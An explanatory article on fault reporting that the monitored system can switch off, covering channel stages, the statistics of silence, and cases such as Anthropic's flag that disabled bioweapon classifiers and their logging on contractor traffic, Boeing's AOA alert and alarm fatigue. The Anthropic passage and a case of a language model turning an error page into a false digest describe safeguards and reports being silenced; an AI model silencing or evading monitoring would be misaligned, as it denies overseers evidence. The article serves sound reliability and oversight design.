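# Fault reporting that the monitored system can switch off, and how to design independent fault channels

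## How a fault report travels and what silence means

Fault reporting means building machines and programs to report their own defects to someone who can fix them. Examples include a car's dashboard warning light, a server's error emails and an airliner's maintenance messages. In most designs, the part that raises the alarm is inside the system it monitors. It uses the same power supply, runs on the same computer and follows settings that the system's operator can change. A crash, a setting or a person can therefore stop the alarm, and the person it was meant to alert receives nothing, just as they would if the system were working properly.

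A small firm might copy its customer database to a backup server at 2 a.m. every night, with a script on that server that emails the administrator if the copy fails. The script sends nothing after a successful copy, because nobody wants a daily email confirming that the backup worked. If the server crashes at 1:30 one night, neither the copy nor the script runs. The administrator finds no error email in the morning, just as after a successful backup, and may well not learn of the crash until she needs the data.

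The crash is a *fault*, a defect or wrong condition in a system, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The script is the *reporter*, the component that detects a fault or records events and tells someone outside the system. The *fault channel* is the whole path of the report, including the script, the mail server, the inbox and the administrator. A *silent failure* is a fault that produces no report, so the system appears healthy.

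Other writers use these words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes a fault, which is a cause, from the error it produces in the system's internal state and the failure that follows if the error reaches the user. It uses "silent failure" for the case where a system delivers no output at all, and calls a failure without a warning signal "unsignaled". Writers on AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) use "silent failure" in a way closer to the broad sense. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the term to an agent that leaves its task incomplete but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no unusual delay.

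### The five stages of a fault channel

A fault report passes through five stages: detection, the decision to report, recording, delivery and action. The administrator sees only the end of this process, so most failures along the way look the same to them.

Detection fails when the reporter checks the wrong thing. If the backup script checks only that the copying program started, a copy that stops halfway counts as a success. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, had lost their network connections, for instance through a driver bug. The manager that watched them relied on heartbeats, regular messages whose absence counts as an alarm. These heartbeats reached it through the host computer rather than the broken network, so the manager kept rating the machines healthy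 until a user complained. The paper calls this a "gray failure", meaning that at least one user of the system observes a problem while the system's own observer does not.

Next, a set of conditions determines whether the system reports the fault. A script may send an email only after three failed attempts, or only for errors above a certain severity. Some of these conditions are *upstream rules*, which take effect before the reporter and determine whether it runs or whether anyone keeps its output. If the conditions block the report, the inbox stays empty even though the machine contains evidence of the fault.

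Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, classified 579 repairs that Microsoft teams made to their monitoring after incidents in 2022. Most of these repairs addressed gaps in detection. About 40% added a missing monitor, 18% added a missing measurement and 10% widened the coverage of an existing monitor. Another 13% corrected the alerting logic, for example a threshold that was too high, and 6% fixed bugs in the monitors' configuration.

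Recording fails when, for example, the disk is full or a program overwrites old entries too soon. An email alert may still go out, but anyone who checks the log later finds no entry and cannot tell whether no fault occurred or the record was lost. If the email takes its contents from the log, the alert is lost too.

If delivery fails, the three stages before it are useless, even if they worked. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a case close to the constructed example. An engineer at the code-hosting company deleted the live database by mistake, and his colleagues found that the store for its regular backups was empty. The backup program had been stopping with an error because its version did not match the database's. The server emailed reports of these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.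 The company recovered most of its data from a copy that an engineer had made for a different purpose about six hours before the deletion.

Finally, a person or machine has to act on the report. A failure at this step leaves more evidence than an earlier one, because the report is still in the inbox for anyone who looks, but the system's users are no better off. Ganatra and colleagues found many outages for which a monitor had sent a low-severity alert beforehand. The on-call engineers had no guide to what the alert meant and did nothing.

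An investigator who can inspect each part of the channel can usually tell which of these breaks occurred. The script's log may show a detected error, the mail server's records may show a rejected message, and the inbox may contain an unread one. The administrator who only glances at her inbox doesn't have this evidence.

### Four ways a report goes wrong

A fault may never produce a report, for example when the server crashes before the script can run. The channel then contains no trace of the fault, and only outside evidence, such as a missing backup file, reveals it.

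Suppression is different because a report, or at least the signal for one, existed and something stopped it. The cause may be a filter, a person or an accident like the one at GitLab. Suppressed reports often leave traces upstream of where they were stopped.

Someone may also alter a report after it is written, for example by changing "copy failed" to "copy complete" in the log. The reader then sees a normal record, with no silence to suggest a fault. Protecting the log against such changes secures its *integrity*, the property that entries have not changed since the reporter wrote them. It does not ensure *completeness*, the property that the log contains every event it should.

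Lastly, a report may be invented, with no event behind it. The familiar form is the false alarm. Avižienis and colleagues list false alarms and missed reports as the two ways a detector can fail. A false all-clear is worse than a false alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a new form, produced by a language model, in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug put the text of an error page into a store of saved data. A language model that later read the text mistook it for news and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. Wu puts four of 22 silent incidents in this class. These incidents show that reports can be invented this way in live use, but they are weak evidence of how common such inventions are elsewhere, because they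 come from a single system and its own operators classified them.

### How much silence proves

Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, analyze what one program can infer when it receives no message from another over a link with a known maximum delay. If the sender always sends a message when some condition is false, and the delay passes without one, the listener can infer that the condition holds. If the sender may crash, the listener can infer only that either the condition holds or a failure has occurred. If the sender would never send a message at the given time under any circumstances, its silence carries no information, as *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) shows.

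The administrator is in the middle position. Either the backup worked or something in the channel did not, and she needs to know how likely the second possibility is. Let *q* be the chance that the reporter is off, and let *d* be its detection rate when it is on, meaning the share of faults for which a report arrives. Then

P(silence | fault) = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)

The first term covers the nights when the reporter is off and would be silent whatever happened. The second covers the nights when it is on and misses the fault. To get from here to the quantity she cares about, let *p* be the chance of a fault on any one night, and ignore false alarms, so that a healthy night is always silent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

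P(fault | silence) = p × P(silence | fault) / [p × P(silence | fault) + (1 − p)]

With *p* = 1%, *d* = 95% and *q* = 5%, P(silence | fault) is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. The chance of a fault after a silent night is then 0.000975 / 0.990975, or about 0.10%.

| Reporter | P(silence given a fault) | P(fault given silence) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly on, d = 95% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 5% chance of being off, d = 95% | 9.75% | 0.10% |
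| 5% chance of being off, d = 100% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Certainly off | 100% | 1% |

Silence from a reporter that is probably on is still decent evidence that there is no fault, since it cuts the chance of a fault to about a tenth of what it was. But a 5% chance that the reporter is off doubles the remaining risk, and a better detector can remove only part of that risk, because P(silence | fault) cannot fall below *q* however high *d* is. A perfect detector with a 5% chance of being off does no better than a 95% detector that is certainly on. Raising *d* to 99.9% lowers P(silence | fault) to 5.1%, and from then on only a smaller *q* will help much.

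In the formula, *q* is the chance that the reporter is off *when a fault occurs*, which can differ greatly from the average chance that it is off. The backup script may run on 95 nights in 100, but a crash of its server always switches it off. For that fault *q* is 100%, and a silent morning does not change the chance that the server crashed. If the reporter is off on half of the nights when something goes wrong, the chance of a fault after a silent night is about 0.53%, five times the figure calculated from the average.

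An administrator who knows roughly how often her system goes wrong should grow more suspicious of the fault reporter as the quiet months add up. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reporter is dead all year, and that otherwise it works all year. If faults strike independently on 1% of nights, a working reporter should produce three or four reports in a year, and has only about a 3% chance of producing none. After a whole year of silence, the chance that the reporter is dead has therefore risen from 5% to about 67%.

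Historians meet the same problem when they argue that an event did not happen because a chronicler fails to mention it. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out a formula by the philosopher Timothy McGrew that multiplies the probabilities that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, it rises to less than 60%. A fault channel has more stages than that. If each of five stages works 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, a report gets through only 77% of the time. For a report to get through 95% of the time, each stage must work 99% of the time.

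Real values of *d* are hard to find. Ganatra and colleagues report that monitors detected 96.7% of incidents across 306 Microsoft services in 2022. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft data up to February 2024 and found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so it was often users who noticed bad answers. Both studies probably overstate how much monitors detect, because neither counts incidents that nobody noticed. *q* is even harder to estimate, because a reporter that has stopped working doesn't record its own outage.

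One solution is to listen to several reporters. Goren and Moses prove that if at most *f* senders can fail, the silence of *f* + 1 senders, each of which would have sent a message if the condition did not hold, is again enough to conclude that it does. In the backup example, two reporters with *d* = 95% and *q* = 5% that fail independently both stay silent on a fault with a probability of just under 1%, and the chance of a fault after a silent night drops to about 0.01%. All of this depends on the reporters failing independently. If one power cut can silence both, the second reporter adds no information on the night of the power cut.

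### Three kinds of independence

A reporter can be more or less independent of the system it monitors. Avižienis and colleagues define system A's dependence on system B as the extent to which B affects A's dependability, which ranges from total dependence to none. A reporter can also be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to consider control, shared parts and records separately.

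Control is about who can change the reporter's settings. If the operator of the backup server can turn off the error emails, or if the backup program's own configuration file contains the line that enables them, then *q* depends on the choices of the party whose faults the emails would expose. The inbox looks the same whether someone muted the emails to hide a fault or muted them during maintenance and forgot to turn them back on.

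Shared parts can be physical, such as a power supply, a disk or a network cable, or logical, such as a software library, a password or a clock. The failure of any shared part can be a *common cause*, a single event that disables both the system and its reporter, or two supposedly separate reporters. Moving the script to a second machine in the same rack protects against a crash of the first machine but not against a power cut, and it helps little if both machines install the same faulty update on the same night.

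An *independent record* is an account of the same events, written and kept by a party or process that the monitored system does not control. One example is a storage company's own list of the files it received each night. Financial auditors work on a similar principle. Under *AS 1105*, a standard of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.

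The silence calculation accounts for control and shared parts, since both affect *q*. It does not account for altered or invented reports, because a report still arrives and looks normal. To catch these, the firm needs the storage company's list directly from the storage company, since the backup server could alter any copy that passes through it.

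## Rules and settings that switch reporting off

Suppose the administrator of the backup server has to replace a disk over a weekend. She doesn't want the nightly copy to run while the disk is out, so she opens the settings file and turns on an option called `maintenance`. The script on the server reads:

```
if not maintenance:
    ok = copy_database()
    if not ok:
        email_admin("copy failed")
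```

On Monday she forgets to turn the option back off. From then on the script makes no copies and sends no emails, and her inbox looks the same as when every copy succeeded. She meant only to pause the copying, but the option also stops the emails about missing copies, because the last two lines are placed so that they run only if `maintenance` is off.

The option is an upstream rule, and for this fault *q* is 100%, as it is for a crash of the server, because the setting that causes the fault also silences the reporter. A truth table, which lists the possible conditions and the result of each, makes the problem easy to see:

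| `maintenance` | New copy exists | Email |
|---|---|---|
| off | yes | none |
| off | no | sent |
| on | no | none |

The administrator sees only the last column, which is the same for a good night and for a night under maintenance. A corrected script has one flag for the copying and another for the email:

```
if not skip_copy:
    copy_database()

if not mute_email:
    if not copy_exists(tonight):
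        email_admin("no new copy", skip_copy)
```

| `skip_copy` | `mute_email` | New copy exists | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | yes | none |
| off | off | no | sent |
| on | off | no | sent |
| off | on | yes | none |
| off | on | no | none |
| on | on | no | none |

With `skip_copy` on and `mute_email` off, the copying stops but the email still goes out, which was impossible with the old script. The new script also checks for tonight's copy instead of waiting for the copying program to return an error, so it covers a night when that program never started. A crash of the whole server still stops both versions from sending email. During the maintenance weekend, the administrator also gets an email each night about something she already knows, and unwanted messages are a common reason why people mute alarms. The message includes the value of `skip_copy`, so she can tell whether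 a setting explains the missing copy.

No single switch should control both an action and its record. This matters most when the action is a safeguard. Losing the record while the safeguard is on hides some of what it stopped, but once the safeguard is off, nothing stops the harm, and the record may be the only way to find out about it.

### The internal-use flag at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, broke this principle for eleven months. It runs its models with classifiers, programs that check exchanges with a model and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed the breach in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), its second published assessment of the dangers of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it in detail.

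Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025. On its human feedback platforms, people working through outside vendors converse with the models or rate their answers. Traffic from these platforms carried a flag that Anthropic meant for internal use only. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers detected, so exchanges that should have raised an alert went through and never reached a reviewer. This lasted until April 2026, and in that time about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic judged that many of the vendors could not have screened out someone with an interest in such weapons.

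A flag of this kind plausibly exists because a company's staff test their own safeguards by typing in alarming requests. Blocking those requests would stop the tests, and logging them would bury real alerts among the staff's own. Most of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's later review came from the company's own teams, which fits this explanation. Using one flag to turn off both blocking and logging may have been a defensible convenience for a few trusted employees, but on the vendors' traffic it removed both the safeguard and the evidence.

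The gap also existed from the day the safeguard was introduced. When an alarm fails after a year of use, the number of alerts drops visibly. On these platforms there had never been any alerts, so nobody had an earlier figure to compare with the zero. A harmless test message, written to trigger the classifier and sent from a contractor's account, would have exposed the problem in the first week.

The flag had stopped the log of alerts, but Anthropic could still investigate afterwards because it had kept the raw transcripts in a store that did not depend on the flag. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent during the affected period and identify harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people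 attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. According to The Next Web, staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly worrying misuse in either group, although a handful of conversations might serve both harmless and harmful ends.

This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has two weak points. First, the review depended on Sonnet 5 to find the bad transcripts, and staff did not see what it missed. Second, staff only sampled the red-teaming transcripts, of which there must have been 378. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have been among those transcripts. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about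 43% of the time.

Anthropic also argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic reasons that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) is less sure, because someone stuck on one step might get past it in a single conversation.

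The transcripts restored the record up to eleven months late, but nothing could be blocked retroactively. Restoring the record depended on how long Anthropic kept its data. The same report describes a plan to retain data from the most capable models for 30 days so that the company can catch attacks spread over many requests. If the contractors' transcripts had been kept for only 30 days, about ten of the eleven months' worth would have been deleted by the time the gap closed.

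The missing reports also affected a safety assessment. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the flag was still in force, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low. It had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since changed the February rating to low, and it writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, because finding that one reporter has not worked for a year should raise the estimate of *q* for every other reporter that the same people set up in the same way. Mowshowitz is struck less by the mistake than by how long such mistakes last and how many people they reach.

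### The stall warning on Air France 447

Anthropic's reporter was off before any misuse occurred. On Air France flight 447, an upstream rule took effect during the emergency. The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too steep. The air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. Sensors on the A330 measure the angle of attack, and a warning sounds in the cockpit when it passes a threshold. At a cruising speed of Mach 0.8, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below that threshold, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators.

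The sensors need a steady flow of air to give a valid reading. At very low speed, their readings mean little and could easily cause a false warning. The A330 measures its speed in three separate channels, and if all three speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat all the angle readings as invalid and the warning can't sound. The BEA says the main reason for this rule is to prevent spurious warnings. An airliner in normal flight never comes near 60 knots, so the designers probably expected the rule to matter only on the ground.

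At 2:10:05 UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. By then the aircraft was falling with its nose up, at an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. Air was striking the speed probes so obliquely that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, so the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. The aircraft stayed in the stall until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, more than two and a half minutes after the warning stopped.

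Reduced to one line, the logic is:

```
warning = (some speed >= 60 knots) and (angle > threshold)
```

When the speed condition is not met, there is no warning, just as when the aircraft is flying well. The designers had used silence both for "not stalled" and for cases where a stall could not be determined. The pilots had few other ways to find out, because the A330 does not show them the angle of attack. A marker on the speed display shows where the warning will start, but it disappears when the flight computers reject the air data.

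The rule could also reverse the meaning of the alarm. If a pilot correctly responds to a deep stall by lowering the nose, the measured speeds may rise above 60 knots, which makes the angle readings valid again and brings the warning back. If the pilot then pulls the nose back up, the warning stops. On a pilots' forum, bearfoil and pattern_is_full (2011) discussed signs of this in the BEA's early account of the flight, in which the warning returned when the pilot lowered the nose, and he then stopped lowering it. A forum thread is a weak source, and even if the order of events is right, it does not prove that the sound made him stop.

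It is also doubtful that a continuous warning would have saved the flight. The pilots did not mention the warning during the 54 seconds when it worked. The BEA's summary describes the accident as a series of six events, from the inconsistent speed readings to the crew's failure to recognize the stall, and the 60-knot rule, which silenced the warning, is not one of them. The captain, however, returned to the cockpit only moments before the warning stopped, so he had hardly any time to hear it.

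The BEA's recommendations included a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds, according to the magazine Flying. On another forum thread, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed a European certification rule that already dealt with the problem by requiring a stall warning, once started, to continue until the angle of attack has come back down to about where the warning began. The warning latches, so missing data leave it in its last state. The drawback is that if a faulty sensor starts the warning and then fails completely, the crew may have to fly with a false alarm that won't stop. For a stall, that is probably the better error, because a crew is more likely to survive a false alarm than a stall they haven't noticed.

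### The disagreement alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX measures the angle of attack with a sensor on each side of the nose. If one fails, the two readings differ, and an "AOA disagree" alert on the pilots' display is supposed to warn them. Boeing also sold a separate indicator that shows the angle itself, as a paid option.

Boeing's requirements called for the alert on every aircraft, with or without the indicator, as on the previous generation of the 737. Info Aéro Québec reprinted the company's statement of May 2019, which sets out what happened instead. The display software that Boeing received linked the alert to the indicator, and so activated it only if the airline had bought the option. In pseudo-code:

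```
if indicator_installed:
    show_angle()
    if sensors_disagree:
        show_alert()
```

This case has the same structure as the backup script, except that a purchasing decision, rather than a maintenance setting, switched the alert off. Airlines that declined the indicator had no reason to suspect that they would also lose the alert. Only about one in five buyers had chosen the indicator, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019). The rest had no working alert, including the operators of the two aircraft that crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

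Unlike the 60-knot rule, this one was a mistake from the start, because it contradicted the written requirement. But both features use the same sensors and appear on the same display, so a programmer could easily have decided to put everything about the angle of attack under one condition.

Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company judged that the error did not affect safety, and told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Updates*, the company reasoned that the alert had never counted as a safety feature and that pilots did not need it to fly the aircraft safely.

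The first official documents after the Lion Air crash did not reveal the error either. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018 and the FAA issued a directive the next day. Both listed the alert as a possible sign of a faulty angle reading but described it as working only on aircraft with the indicator, which a reader could have taken for the intended design. Boeing told the FAA about its engineers' 2017 findings only after both documents were out. A spokesman for Southwest, a large US operator of the MAX, told Claims Journal (2019) that the airline learned only after the crash that its alerts did not work without the indicator.

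In December 2018 a Boeing safety review board reconsidered the missing alert and confirmed that it was not a safety issue, according to Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. Boeing was judging its own omission and had obvious reasons to prefer this answer. But Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors in their 2019 final report on Lion Air 610. A miscalibrated sensor had already caused trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. Because no alert appeared, that crew could not write it down, and the mechanics who worked on the aircraft overnight lacked the clue that would have pointed them to the sensor.

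The two assessments differ partly because Boeing and the investigators had different readers in mind. Boeing asked whether pilots need the message to keep the aircraft under control. The investigators also asked what a mechanic would have done with it the next morning. A fault report is often most useful after the event, to someone who wasn't there, and a decision to treat it as optional can easily overlook that person. Boeing did agree to make the alert work on every MAX before the type returned to service, whether or not the airline had bought the indicator.

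### Swallowed exceptions

Software contains many small rules of this kind, and programmers write most of them in passing. When an operation in a program fails, many programming languages raise an exception, a signal that travels up through the program until it reaches some code written to handle it. If no code handles it, the program usually stops with an error message. A programmer can prevent that with a handler that does nothing:

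```
try:
    save(record)
except any_error:
    pass
```

Programmers say such code swallows the exception. If the disk is full, `save` fails, the handler discards the exception and the program carries on as though it had saved the record. The line `pass` removes both the response to the fault and the report of it.

A programmer may write an empty handler because they believe the operation can't fail, or because they don't want a minor failure to crash a program that thousands of people are using. The Java compiler rejects some operations unless the program deals with their exceptions, and an empty handler is the quickest way to get the code to compile. Often the programmer means to write a proper handler later.

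The classic study of the consequences, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), traced a random sample of 198 user-reported failures from trigger to effect. The failures came from five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, affecting all or most of a system's users. In 92% of these, the first stage of the fault channel had worked. The software had detected and signaled a nonfatal error, and the damage came from handling that error wrongly.

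Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error because it was empty or only wrote a line to the log. In another 8%, it shut down the whole cluster over an exception that could have been harmless, and in 2% it contained little more than a note such as "TODO". Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches code for these three patterns. They ran it on nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found.

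These figures are more than a decade old and come from five systems, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is today. Like the Microsoft figures on monitoring, they also exclude faults that nobody noticed, because each case began with a user's report.

Recording an error is not enough by itself either. In one of the cases, an HBase handler logged an error when a recovery step failed and then moved on, and the system lost data. The developers fixed it by making the handler retry the step. Under the principle of separate switches, a handler should therefore record an error whatever it decides to do about it, and should not treat logging the error as having dealt with it.

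### A security policy that blocks the error reporter

An upstream rule can also sit entirely outside the program whose faults it hides. Many websites include a small script that catches errors in the visitor's browser and sends them to a monitoring company. The website's developers rely on these reports, since the errors happen on other people's computers. The same website may send each page with a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that tells the browser where it may load scripts from and which addresses the page may contact. A strict policy can be as short as one line:

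```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'
```

This line tells the browser to connect only to the website's own address. It is a sensible precaution, because an attacker who plants a script in the page usually wants to send stolen data somewhere else, and the policy stops the script from doing so directly. But an error reporter also gathers information in the page and sends it to another company's server. Unless somebody has added that server to the list, the browser blocks the reports, and if the reporter's script comes from the same server, it never loads.

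The browser logs the blocked request in its developer console, but that console is on the visitor's computer and few visitors open it. The developers see their error count drop to zero on the day the new policy goes live. If other changes went live that day, the developers may well take the drop for an improvement. A security team that has never heard of the error reporter may have written the policy, so this can happen without anyone making a careless decision.

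As a remedy, the policy format lets a website name an address to which the browser should report anything the policy blocks. The browser sends these reports itself, without using the page's own scripts. It also has a trial mode, in which it reports what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Before enforcing a new policy, a team can run it in this mode for a week and may find its own error reporter among the violations.

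## Alarms that people switch off

By the second night of the maintenance weekend, the administrator may well choose to mute the emails about a copy she knows is missing, even though the alarm and its rules are working correctly.

People switch off alarms mainly because the alarms are wrong or useless so often that they disrupt work, or because the alarms are right and whoever controls them doesn't want anyone to hear them. A better alarm may solve the first problem, but it gives someone who wants to hide a fault more reason to switch it off. The two motives can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because anyone who wants to hide a fault can complain about false alarms.

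### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

Suppose a storage company checks 100,000 backup files a night, and 100 of them are damaged. Its checking program detects 99% of damaged files and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, so it flags 99 damaged files and 999 good ones. An engineer who opens all 1,098 finds damage in only 9% of them, although the program classifies 99% of all files correctly.

With *p* for the share of files that are damaged, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

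P(fault | alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

| Conditions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| p = 0.1%, d = 99%, f = 1% | 9.0% |
| Same, but d = 100% | 9.1% |
| Same, but f = 0.1% | 49.8% |
| Same, but f = 0.01% | 90.8% |
| Same, but p = 1% | 50.0% |

Catching more of the damaged files hardly helps, because the good files outnumber them by 999 to 1 and produce nearly all the alarms. The company has to cut false alarms or run the check only on files that are more likely to be damaged.

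An engineer who has opened ten good files in a row has little reason to hurry to the eleventh. But the program is still worth having. Only one of the 98,902 files it does not flag is damaged, so a file with no alarm has about a 0.001% chance of being damaged, compared with 0.1% for files overall. If the engineer mutes the program, a file with no alarm again has a 0.1% chance of being damaged. A second check of the same accuracy, run only on the flagged files, would leave about 108 alarms, of which 91% would be correct. This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the same odd file format triggers false alarms in both, the second check will not remove them.

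### Alarm overload in intensive care

Hospitals have measured this problem in detail. Bedside monitors in intensive care track a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the heart's rhythm looks abnormal. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for all 461 patients treated in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. Because they included every patient, they could not have selected those with unusually frequent alarms.

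The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. The hospital had set them to sound only for the kinds of alarm it considered clinically important, but 381,560 alarms were still audible. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse-scientists then reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six audible types, using the stored heart traces and, where available, the blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat, and was about two-thirds for a stopped heart. When pairs of reviewers rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

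Many of the causes were ordinary. Movement such as toothbrushing can look like a dangerous rhythm on most of the monitor's traces. Staff had turned on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and the monitor could misclassify paced beats as an abnormal rhythm. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the traces, produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This makes the overall percentage less typical, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

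*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research with more favorable figures, in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% false. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. A valid alarm reports something real, but it is actionable only if it calls for treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) puts the actionable share in intensive care below 23%. Many real events don't meet the threshold for treatment. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. These counts leave out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself.

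Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them, and the evidence on response is weaker. They recount a death in 2010 at a well-known hospital, where a monitor repeatedly signaled a low heart rate and nobody on the unit remembered hearing it. Federal investigators blamed *alarm fatigue*, the loss of responsiveness that comes from hearing too many alarms. In a survey of children's intensive care nurses, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024), the average fatigue score was 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable and 35.4 where more than 70% were. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether useless alarms wear nurses out or worn-out nurses judge more alarms to be useless. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) describes how fatigued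 nurses then ignore alarms or turn them off inappropriately.

### The inhibited alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, the alarms disturbed people who were asleep. Transocean owned the rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when gas from the well exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), detectors around the rig sent signals to a panel on the bridge and to others in the engine control room and at the driller's workstation. The general alarm, which warns everyone aboard, did not sound automatically. An officer on the bridge was supposed to sound it once two or more gas detectors had gone off.

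Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that he had found the system "inhibited" about a year before the explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he was told that everyone from the rig's manager down "did not want people to wake up at 3 a.m." because of false alarms. He said he had complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

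The accounts differ on what the crew had inhibited. The newspaper says it was the general alarm. The Coast Guard, citing the same witness, writes that the crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors, so that a detection appeared on the panel but no alarm sounded. The difference matters for judging Transocean's reply. Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010) quotes a statement in which the company said that the general alarm's configuration was intentional and followed maritime practice, and that the rig's hundreds of individual alarms were in good condition and "not bypassed".

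Transocean expanded on this a year later in its response to the Coast Guard's draft report, summarized in *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon* (Dittrick, 2011). The company said an officer had sounded the general alarm by hand, as the design intended. It added that the Coast Guard itself forbids systems that sound the alarm automatically, because repeated false alarms cause injuries and lead crews to stop taking the alarm seriously.

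This is a good argument for putting a person between the detectors and the general alarm, but not for silencing the detectors, because that person needs to notice their alerts first. The Coast Guard's final report also contradicts the claim that nothing was bypassed, finding that some gas detectors were out of order or in bypass when the rig exploded.

It is much less clear whether any of this changed the outcome. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge at about 9:50 p.m. The officer on watch acknowledged them but did not sound the general alarm until the explosions had begun. "It was a lot to take in," she testified. When the engine control room phoned to ask what was happening, she did not mention the gas or tell the engineers to shut down the engines, which can ignite gas. Nobody had trained her to do so. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the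 explosions near the engines, but it would also have cut the power that held the rig in position over the well. Of the five stages, detection and delivery worked at least in part, and the channel failed at the last stage, action.

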